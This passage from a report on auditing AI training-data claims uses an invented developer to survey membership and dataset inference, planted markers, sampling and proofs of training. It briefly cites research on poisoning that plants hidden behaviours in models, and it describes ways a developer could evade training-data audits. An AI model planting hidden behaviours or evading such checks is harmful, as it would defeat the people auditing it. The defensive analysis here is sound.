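These results left open whether the tests were weak or whether training leaves hardly any trace. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried to settle this with a far more expensive test. They trained more than 4,000 models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on random subsets of a large collection of web text. For each document, about half of the 128 reference models had trained on it and half had not. The test then compared how likely the suspect model's result would be in each group:

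score = (probability of the result if the model trained on the document) ÷ (probability if it did not)

The test did better than guessing, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model that trained once on a dataset of the usual size, and it was only 0.553 for the largest model. The AUC rose when training repeated the data, from 0.573 after the first pass to 0.797 after the tenth for a model with 140 million parameters. For a model of the same size that trained once, 713 of the 1,000 documents with the highest scores were in the training data. Picking at random would have found about 500, because half of all the documents were training data.

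Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran probably the cleanest experiment so far. They used OLMo 2 1B, a model whose training data and methods are public, and repeated a late stage of its training with some of the data replaced. They sorted new documents into 7,814 pairs with similar subjects, lengths and difficulty, and inserted one document from each pair, chosen at random. The original model served as a nearly perfect reference, better than any a real auditor would have, because it had trained on the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

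In the main analysis, which covered 4,832 pairs whose inserted document appeared once, the model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner in 85.4 per cent of pairs. Training had clearly left a trace. But the test caught only 3.8 per cent of inserted documents at a 1 per cent false positive rate, or 8.8 per cent after an adjustment for how noisy each document's score was. At the 3.8 per cent rate, the share of flagged documents that the model had really trained on would depend heavily on the mix:

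| Share of disputed documents in the training data | Share of flagged documents in the training data |
|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 17% |
| 50% | 79% |

Without a reference model, the best score had an AUC of 0.566.

Some documents are much easier to detect than others. With a separate threshold for each type of text, the test caught 52 per cent of short posts from a question-and-answer website but 5.5 per cent of scientific papers. Papers that the researchers inserted eight times were also far easier to detect than those inserted once. The test caught 79 per cent of them, although there were only about 100 pairs at that level. Later training reduced the effect of documents from the start of the stage to at most about a fifth of its peak by the end. By contrast, 89 per cent of the average effect survived the further training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, so Larkfield could not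 count on that step to hide what it had used.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), another study of OLMo 2, supports the same conclusion. It ran 18 tests on models with up to 32 billion parameters, using comparison texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, date and quality. The best tests reached an average AUC of 0.68. One of them, among the oldest and simplest, adjusts the model's score for how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. Without the matched texts, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42, some rising and others falling.

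The exception was purpose-built mathematics problems, on which the better tests averaged an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.59 on everything else. An auditor might therefore have a good chance of detecting that a developer had trained on a mathematics benchmark, if someone had held back comparable problems that the developer could not have used. Datasheets have no question about whether a developer trained on a benchmark.

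These results may not carry over to frontier models, which are much larger. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, detection improved between 1 billion and 13 billion parameters and then levelled off, while Hayes and colleagues found no steady relationship with size. Nobody outside the companies has a frontier model with known training data to test this on.

### Testing a whole collection

The newspaper only has to show that Larkfield used its archive, not that it used any particular article, so it can combine many weak signals. Researchers call this dataset inference.

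The experiment by Banaei and colleagues shows why pooling works. The average difference between an inserted document and its partner was 0.0221 units of log-probability per token, and the standard deviation across pairs was 0.0309. The difference was therefore about 0.71 standard deviations, too small to settle a single case. Averaging over *n* pairs divides the noise by the square root of *n*. For a test with a 5 per cent false positive rate and an 80 per cent chance of detecting real use, the standard formula gives

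*n* = ((1.64 + 0.84) ÷ 0.71)² ≈ 12.2

so 13 pairs are enough. With a weaker reference model, the published version of OLMo 2 from before the stage began, the test needed 87 pairs. A large newspaper could easily supply that many articles, but it would struggle to find a matching set that Larkfield had certainly not used.

Without a matching set, pooling can make a wrong answer look certain. Scientific papers made up about 90 per cent of the inserted text, and training on them also improved the model's predictions for papers it had not trained on. This improvement was larger than the effect of including a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 papers that they had not inserted with posts from the question-and-answer website, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9 per cent of trials. If Larkfield had trained on a rival newspaper's reports of the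 same events, a careless test could wrongly indicate that it had used both newspapers, and testing more articles would make the auditor more confident in that error.

The researchers who introduced dataset inference for language models suggested using unpublished drafts as comparison text. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise two objections in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. A finished article is usually better written than its drafts, so a model may predict it better without having trained on it. Publication also changes other text on the web. In their example, J. K. Rowling picks her hero's name at random and could have called him Leo Osborne. A model trained on Wikipedia but not on the novels would still find "Harry Potter" far more likely than "Leo Osborne", because so many people have written about the books.

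Their more basic argument is that nobody can work out the false positive rate for a closed model. An auditor would have to retrain the model many times without the disputed text and count how often the test still gave a positive result. Outsiders have neither the data nor the money for that. A developer could also challenge the test in court by running it on texts that closely resemble the disputed one. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that such tests often mistook items similar to the training data for training data.

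This is a strong argument against treating a test result as proof. But a regulator could reasonably require less evidence to ask questions, and a suspicious result from a carefully matched comparison might justify demanding Larkfield's crawl logs.

Researchers have tried to make dataset inference more practical. *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data* (2025) proposes using synthetic comparison text, and warns that a dishonest data owner could supply skewed comparison text to incriminate a developer. Two other methods are designed for commercial services, which often return only text, without the probabilities that most tests need. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM*, train some small models with the disputed dataset and others without it, and check which group the suspect model resembles more. *Hey, That's My Data! Token-Only Dataset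 Inference in Large Language Models* (2025) describes training the suspect model further on part of the dataset and measuring how its output shifts. Both methods reduce the access an auditor needs, but Zhang and colleagues' point about related text elsewhere on the web probably still applies to them.

### When a model repeats a text

A judge may be most persuaded by a model that continues an article word for word from its opening lines. A model's failure to do this proves very little because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model can memorise content that it rarely or never reproduces. Hayes and colleagues tried to extract the 713 training documents that their test had correctly ranked among its top 1,000. They estimated that even the easiest one would take about 230,000 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of success.

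A model's ability to repeat a text doesn't prove that it was trained on that text either. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters and found 151,598 training passages, each 50 tokens long, that it could complete exactly when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of these passages from the data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model could still complete about 40 per cent of the passages.

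The explanation was that the remaining data contained near-duplicates, with small differences, of every surviving passage the researchers looked up. When they also removed any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a deleted passage, the share fell to about 1 per cent, and what survived was increasingly predictable material such as counting in Roman numerals. Much of what models repeat is standard wording. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 1B, reports that software licences and other boilerplate were common among the passages the model could complete.

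A developer could also exploit the gap. Liu and colleagues took recent texts, including part of a *New York Times* article, and created as many as 2,000 damaged copies of each, for instance by replacing many of the tokens with random ones or switching letters between capitals and lower case. After a little further training on copies with half the tokens replaced, even a model with half a billion parameters could complete one of the originals exactly. Larkfield could use this method to train on an article and then truthfully report that a search of its data found no matching phrases.

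Long and distinctive passages are still good evidence. Zhang and colleagues accept verbatim extraction as sound proof if the output is long and hard to guess and the prompt does not give it away. Liu and colleagues' results don't really contradict this, because the information in each passage had still reached the model, through near-copies if not exact ones. If Larkfield's model reproduced a full page of a novel, it would therefore be very hard for Larkfield to maintain that its data contained nothing from the book. The output would not show where Larkfield got the page, which might have come from a pirate library or a long quotation on a fan's website.

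### Markers planted in advance

A data owner who plans ahead can create a fair comparison. Suppose the newspaper generates 1,000 random strings of letters and digits, picks one at random, hides it in the code of its web pages and keeps the other 999 private. After Larkfield releases its model, an auditor scores all 1,000 strings. If Larkfield did not train on the pages, the published string is no more likely to score well than any of the others.

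Zhang and colleagues turn this into a guarantee. If the owner draws the marker at random from *N* candidates, and the model does not depend on which one the owner drew, the chance that the marker ranks among the top *k* is at most *k* ÷ *N*. The newspaper could accuse Larkfield only when its string ranked in the top ten, and the risk of a false accusation would be at most 1 per cent. The guarantee holds whatever the model's design or size, and the test requires no retraining. But the string must be so meaningless that nobody will discuss it or build on it. The newspaper would also need to prove that it had chosen the string beforehand, perhaps by leaving a sealed copy of the list with a regulator.

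If 500 publishers each ran the test and accepted a 1 per cent risk of a false match, about five would accuse a developer that had used none of their work. A regulator would probably want a much stricter limit, which the newspaper could meet by drawing its string from a million candidates.

The guarantee limits false accusations but does not ensure that a marker will work. Larkfield's ordinary cleaning software might delete hidden code, and a string that appears once in 4 trillion words would probably leave too faint a trace to detect. The newspaper could repeat the string on thousands of pages, but Larkfield could then find and remove it more easily. Markers also can't help detect the use of text that a developer copied before the owner added them, which presumably includes most of the training text for current models.

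A watermark spreads the marker through the writing. In one method, a secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and the software that produces the text slightly favours words from one of them. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up the same preference. Zhang and colleagues report that researchers have detected this preference when only 5 per cent of the training text had a watermark. *LexiMark* (2025) describes replacing selected words in existing text. When a model had trained on 35 per cent of a marked collection, comparing 50 records from the collection with 50 others was enough to give a statistically significant result. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a test for watermarked data that needs only the model's written replies, though it looks for data that a developer used to adapt an existing model. A newspaper might reasonably refuse to let software change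 its reporters' words, so hidden strings may suit it better.

### Which answers a test could contradict

The table applies these methods to statements that Larkfield might make in a datasheet or a public summary.

| Larkfield's statement | What an auditor could learn from the model alone |
|---|---|
| "We did not use this newspaper's articles" | A planted marker could contradict it; a matched comparison could raise suspicion |
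| "We stopped collecting data in July" | A marker that first appeared in August could contradict it |
| "We removed medical records" | A distinctive record in the model's output could contradict it |
| "The crawl has 8 billion pages" | Nothing useful |
| "Users consented" | Nothing |
| "We paid contractors fairly" | Nothing |
| "These five sources are all we used" | A test might expose a missing source that someone had thought to look for, but could never show that the list was complete |

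A negative result would not confirm any of these statements. In Banaei and colleagues' main experiment, the basic test missed more than 96 per cent of the documents the model had trained on, even with a nearly perfect reference model. To confirm a statement, an auditor would need the company's records or a technical proof that the company had helped to produce.

The tests are therefore most useful against a specific denial, and developers have published few of those. If Larkfield wrote only that it had used "publicly available data", finding the newspaper's marker in the model would not prove that statement false. A regulator could make the tests more useful by requiring developers to tell data owners, on request, whether their data was used in training. If Larkfield then falsely denied using the newspaper's data, a planted marker might expose the lie.

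## Sampling, sealed records and proofs of training

Larkfield, the invented developer, could make much of its datasheet checkable while keeping its data secret if it cooperated with an auditor. It would commit to a fixed dataset before training, let the auditor examine a random sample, and keep a record that connects the data to the model. The first two steps take few resources and rest on well-understood mathematics. Connecting the data to the model is much harder, and the published demonstrations are far below frontier scale.

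### Fixing the data before training

Larkfield could publish one checksum for its whole web crawl, but an auditor would then have to process all 8 billion pages to check that a single page was in the crawl. A Merkle tree, which is a tree of hashes, avoids this. A hash is a type of checksum, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same hash.

1. Larkfield numbers its pages and calculates a hash of each.
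2. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one value, the root, remains.
3. It publishes the root and the number of pages before training starts.
4. The auditor draws page numbers at random. For each number, Larkfield hands over the page and the neighbouring hash at every level of the tree.
5. The auditor recalculates the path from the page to the top. If the result matches the published root, the page was in the fixed set.

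A tree over 8 billion pages has 33 levels, so the auditor needs 33 hashes per page, or about a kilobyte. The root does not reveal the pages, so Larkfield could print it in a public datasheet.

Larkfield must not be able to predict which pages the auditor will draw. *SciCheck* (2026), a system for checking scientists' training runs, takes its random numbers from data that does not exist until after the commitment, such as the next block on a public ledger. *ReplayAudit* (2026) uses a public beacon, a service that publishes random numbers. Either method would prevent Larkfield from choosing ten million clean pages for the auditor to read.

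A regulator could also hold the full list of page hashes, which would take up about 256 gigabytes. If a newspaper asked whether an article was in the crawl, the regulator could hash the article and look for a match. But if even one comma had changed, the hashes wouldn't match. Larkfield would also have good reason to keep the list confidential, because a rival could use it to check whether any public page was in the crawl.

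### What a random sample can find

Suppose a share *p* of the documents in the sealed set has some defect, and the auditor examines *n* documents at random. The chance of finding at least one defective document is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If 1 per cent of the documents are defective, a sample of 299 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The size of the corpus hardly matters, so about 300 documents would be enough for a corpus of a million pages or of 8 billion.

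Rare defects require a far larger sample. If someone had hidden 250 documents among one billion, the auditor would need to sample about 12 million for the same 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. At a minute each, reading them would take 200,000 hours, or about a year for 100 people. Even 250 documents could matter. Research on poisoning, in which someone plants training examples to give a model a hidden behaviour, has found that the number of examples required stays nearly constant as the dataset grows.

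These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every defect. If reviewers notice only half of the defective documents, the effective *p* is halved and the sample has to grow from 299 to about 600. Software can read 12 million pages much faster than people can, but it can also miss defects.

The auditor should also sample each source separately. Only 400,000 of Larkfield's 9.2 billion items are programming tasks, so 300 items drawn from the whole corpus would probably include none of them.

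| Larkfield's claim about the sealed data | What a sample could show |
|---|---|
| "Fewer than 1 per cent of pages contain medical records" | 299 pages without one would be good evidence |
| "About 60 per cent of pages are in English" | 1,000 pages would give the share to within about three percentage points |
| "We removed duplicates" | Little by itself; the auditor has to search the whole set for copies of the sampled pages |
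| "There are no instructions for growing dangerous viruses" | A sample could disprove the claim but never establish it |
| "We used no other sources" | Nothing, because every sampled page comes from the sealed set |

Sampling suits claims about shares and averages, such as a claim that a dataset meets China's pass marks for training data. Checking a claim that something is completely absent requires a search of every document, and that search is only as reliable as its detection method.

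### The sealed data may not be the training data

Larkfield could seal a clean crawl, pass every test on it, and train its model on a different one. The auditor needs evidence that the sealed data, and nothing else, produced the model's weights.

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, divide this problem into two parts. The developer's account of the training run must be genuine, and the developer must be unable to find a second dataset that would fit the same model equally well. An auditor could in principle repeat the whole run, but a government that did this for every developer would need as much computing power as all of them combined. Small differences between processors would also prevent an exact match.

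### Re-running part of the training

Earlier schemes called proof-of-learning were meant to show who had trained a model. The trainer saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at intervals during training, and a verifier repeated the training between some of them. Other researchers then found ways to forge the record. A dishonest trainer could pick a convenient starting point, or construct or reorder the data so that training led towards weights it already had. On small networks, forged records could also support false claims about the training data.

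Choi and colleagues designed their method to resist these forgeries. The developer gives the verifier a training transcript, which contains the data, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. The verifier then makes several checks:

1. The developer must calculate a hash from the entire dataset and use it to generate the model's starting weights and the order of the documents. Changing one character in one document would produce a completely different order. The developer therefore cannot write documents to push the model in a chosen direction at a chosen moment.
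2. Just after a model trains on a document, it predicts that document unusually well, and the effect then fades. The verifier tests 1 per cent of the documents from each interval to see whether the peak comes at the right checkpoint.
3. If an interval looks suspicious, the verifier repeats the training from the checkpoint before it and compares the result with the next one.

The first two checks use about 1.3 per cent as much computing power as the original training, not counting any re-runs. Choi and colleagues trained a model with 124 million parameters on about 8.8 billion tokens, and also tested published checkpoints of models with up to 1 billion parameters. The memory test detected transcripts that joined two separate runs or contained invented checkpoints.

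The memory test could not detect undeclared data, because the verifier did not know which documents to test. Re-running an interval revealed the additions, even when they made up only 5 per cent of its data. But the verifier has to pick the right interval, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest addition to a few intervals would escape detection. They say the method cannot yet detect copyright violations, so it would not help a novelist whose book was one of millions.

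Two further limits would affect Larkfield. The method does not work for reinforcement learning, because the developer cannot hash text that the model has not yet written. It also gives the verifier the data, code and weights that Larkfield wants to protect. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated computer cluster that both sides trust. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly proposes a mutually trusted data centre that would re-run parts of the training.

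The largest recent demonstration is *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026). Its system writes a signed entry for every update to the model, with a hash of the data used and fingerprints of the weights before and after the update. During training, it repeats about 1 per cent of the updates, chosen at random, and compares the results with the entries. A verifier can later ask whether a particular document was in the training data. The system slowed training of a 2.02-billion-parameter model by at most 19 per cent. That test used two processors and 100 million tokens, so it measured the slowdown from keeping the record and was not a full training run.

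In Liu and Sharma's experiments, the system caught undeclared data almost every time if there was enough of it to poison the model. But they had spread the data evenly over the run, which, by the sampling formula, probably made it easier to catch. If the system repeats each update with a probability of 1 per cent, it has a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one of 299 false updates but only a 1 per cent chance of catching a single one. In Choi and colleagues' main experiment, one update used 491,520 tokens, enough for 250 documents of almost 2,000 tokens each. It is uncertain whether a model would learn as much from 250 documents in one update as from the same documents spread out, but an auditor could not rely on a developer to spread them.

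The fast version of the system also depends on a disguised program that runs on the trainer's computers. Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer cannot alter or imitate this program. That assumption may be reasonable for a public leaderboard of research models, such as the one they built, but it is a strong one for a frontier company that has skilled engineers and is worried about a copyright suit.

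Other systems differ mainly in how much they store. In *ReplayAudit*, which checks a company that fine-tunes a model for a customer, the company saves the full state of training at fixed intervals. If the interval were 100 steps, an auditor who picked step 250 would start from step 200 and repeat 50 steps. Saving more often shortens the re-run but takes more storage. *OVIG* (2026) describes the same trade-off and notes that honest re-runs can differ slightly between processors. Auditors therefore have to tolerate small differences, and a developer might hide a small change among them. Choi and colleagues list small changes to the weights among the attacks they cannot detect.

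### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets an auditor verify a statement about secret data without seeing the data. For training, the statement would be that a declared procedure, applied to the committed dataset, produced the committed model. Larkfield would express every calculation in the training run as equations and generate a short proof that they all hold. The auditor could check this proof without repeating any training or trusting Larkfield's computers.

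The difficulty is that the proof takes a long time to generate. Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks*, tested their system, Kaizen, on an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. Proving each training step of 16 images took 22 minutes. The finished proof was 1.36 megabytes, and a verifier could check it in about a tenth of a second, however long the training had lasted. At 22 minutes a step, it would take 275 days to prove a run of 18,000 steps, the length of Choi and colleagues' main experiment, and their model was 12 times as large as the network Kaizen was tested on.

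*zkDL* (2023) reports a time of less than a second per update for a different network with 10 million parameters. Even if the time grew only in proportion to the model's size, a single update on 64 examples would take more than a day for a model with one trillion parameters.

Newer work mostly reduces what the proof has to cover. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) starts from a public model and proves only the fine-tuning, mainly for methods that train a small set of added parameters. *ZKPROV* (2025) ties a model to datasets that an authority has signed, without proving every training step. Either might suit a hospital that adapts an existing model to its own records. An auditor of Larkfield would also want to know about the training that came before fine-tuning.

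In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) propose a proof about the finished model rather than its training. The developer commits to the weights, the auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the model predicts it. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the operations they measured took 131 seconds to prove. The proof does not show what the model was trained on, but it could improve membership inference on closed models, because an auditor would get trustworthy scores for disputed articles without seeing the weights.

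Liang and colleagues think that proving every step of a large language model's training is impractical with current techniques. Peigné, Nguyen and Wang are more optimistic, and argue in a June 2026 paper, which Liu and Sharma cite, that zero-knowledge verification of frontier training is possible.

Even a perfect proof of training would not show that the developer had made fair choices. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, point out that a developer can bias a model by choosing the random seed, the number that determines the random parts of training, and still run every step correctly. They propose proving instead that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one. But this works only for convex problems, a simple type that excludes the neural networks behind frontier models.

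### Signed statements from secure hardware

Some processors can run a program in an isolated area that the computer's owner cannot read or alter. In a process called attestation, the processor then signs a statement of which program ran, with hashes of the inputs and outputs, using a key that the manufacturer certifies. An auditor who trusts the manufacturer can rely on the statement without seeing the data.

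*Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) applies this to datasheets. A short script runs inside the secure area and calculates a property of a dataset, such as the proportion of women in a census file. The processor then signs the result together with a hash of the dataset. The signed results become entries in what the paper calls a verifiable property card. For Larkfield's crawl, the script might count the pages that a medical-record detector flags. The auditor would read the script and check the signature without opening the crawl.

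Further entries can connect the dataset to a model and the model to its test scores. The added work was small, at most about 2 per cent for the dataset properties and 0.3 per cent for training. But the largest model had only 14.7 million parameters, and all the training ran on an ordinary processor instead of the graphics processors (GPUs) that developers normally use. A model with 2 million parameters that only sorted film reviews into positive and negative took more than two days to train on 37,500 reviews.

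Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, extended the approach to a secure GPU, training a model with 124 million parameters and fine-tuning others with up to 8 billion. Large datasets do not fit in protected memory, so Larkfield could show the auditor one version of a file and swap it on disk before training reached it. *PAL\*M* therefore hashes each record, together with its position, when training reads it. This added about 6 per cent to the training time and about 74 per cent to the time needed to compute simple statistics on the dataset, which involves little other work.

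The system can also attest that one dataset came from running a given program on another. Larkfield could use this to connect its raw crawl to the filtered version, and the filtered version to the model. The auditor could then confirm that the filter ran on all the data, instead of relying on the developer's answer to the datasheet's question about cleaning.

Chantasantitam and colleagues exclude physical attacks on the hardware. This omission is serious for an audit because Larkfield would have the machines in its own building. An auditor might want seals, cameras or a neutral data centre as well.

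Secure GPUs are improving quickly. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) described them as unable to handle work spread over several GPUs. By August, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) described encrypted links between the GPUs in one system. But frontier training can involve thousands of GPUs in many systems, and Chantasantitam and colleagues leave proofs of distributed training to future work. Speed may be a smaller obstacle. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that secure GPUs run a model with 8 billion parameters less than 7 per cent slower, and one with 70 billion almost no slower, though running a model is easier than training it.

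A developer could also train on its usual machines and use secure hardware only for the checks. In *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026), the provider records hashes during fine-tuning, and secure processors later recalculate selected parts. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) likewise runs the checks in a secure area and the heavy calculations on ordinary GPUs. This looks like the most promising design for Larkfield, because nobody outside the company would have to see the data during a re-run, and most of the work could run at full speed.

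### The distance from a frontier model

| Demonstration | Largest model | Added cost | What the auditor has to accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | 124 million parameters trained; 1 billion tested | 1.3% for the tests, plus re-runs | Small additions may escape |
| Liu and Sharma | 2.02 billion | Up to 19% more time | The trainer cannot tamper with the recording program |
| Abbaszadeh and colleagues | 10 million | 22 minutes per step | Standard cryptographic assumptions |
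| Duddu and colleagues | 14.7 million | Up to 0.3% for training | The chip maker's security |
| Chantasantitam and colleagues | 124 million trained; 8 billion fine-tuned | About 6% for training | The chip maker's security, and no physical tampering |

Suppose Larkfield's model has one trillion parameters and was trained on 6 trillion tokens. It would be about 500 times as large as Liu and Sharma's biggest model and would have processed 60,000 times as many tokens as their overhead test. The length of the run is probably a smaller problem than the number of processors, because they measured the slowdown as a proportion of each step. Thousands of processors that fail, restart and exchange data are harder to record faithfully than two processors.

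Storing the checkpoints would be burdensome but feasible. If checkpoints took 12 bytes per parameter, each checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model would fill 12 terabytes, and a thousand would fill 12 petabytes. The auditor would also need hardware that could run a model of that size, or supervised time on Larkfield's.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that audits relying on proofs of training were not yet feasible. New work has since reduced the computation these proofs require for models of a few billion parameters, but none of this work covers a complete frontier run, from the first random weights to the finished chatbot. Reinforcement learning would need a different kind of commitment. Larkfield could seal its 400,000 tasks and scoring programs in advance, but it could only hash the model's attempts as the model produced them.

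### What proof leaves to other evidence

If the methods worked at full scale, they would help verify that a list of training data is complete, which Shen and colleagues consider very difficult. A record that accounted for every update, from random starting weights to the finished model, would rule out a hidden source. But the guarantee would cover only the files, not the data that shaped their contents. Larkfield's synthetic passages came from an older model, and a proof about the new model would not show what the older one was trained on.

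| Larkfield's statement | What a proof could establish | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| "We used these five sources" | These files, and no others, produced this model | Where the files came from |
| "We removed medical records" | This filter ran on every page and removed this many | Whether the filter recognises medical records, and how many are acceptable |
| "We licensed the news archive" | The files match those the publisher signed | Whether the contract allows training, and whether the publisher held the rights |
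| "Users consented" | Every conversation has a consent record | Whether the notice gave users a real choice |
| "We paid contractors fairly" | The payment file gives this average | Whether the file is honest, and what counts as fair |
| "We chose pages for their quality" | This ranking program selected them | Why Larkfield wrote the program that way |

Duddu and colleagues accept that hardware cannot establish provenance and rely instead on certificates from trusted outsiders. A news publisher could provide one by signing a hash of its archive on delivery, but nobody could do the same for 8 billion pages from the open web.

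A proof can also be valid when the description of the data is wrong. Chantasantitam and colleagues trained their model on BookCorpus, which they describe as 74 million unpublished novels, but Bandy and Vincent had counted 7,185 different books in it. The larger figure is probably the number of text records, since the experiment divided that many among its eight workers. The processor's signature covers the hash of the data, so it would be valid with either description. Someone still has to read the files to check the description.

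Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about a whole company from one component examined alone. An auditor would not learn from a proof about Larkfield's released model that engineers had trained a second model for internal use, or that someone had objected to a dataset and lost the argument. They would have to interview the engineers and read the company's records to find out.
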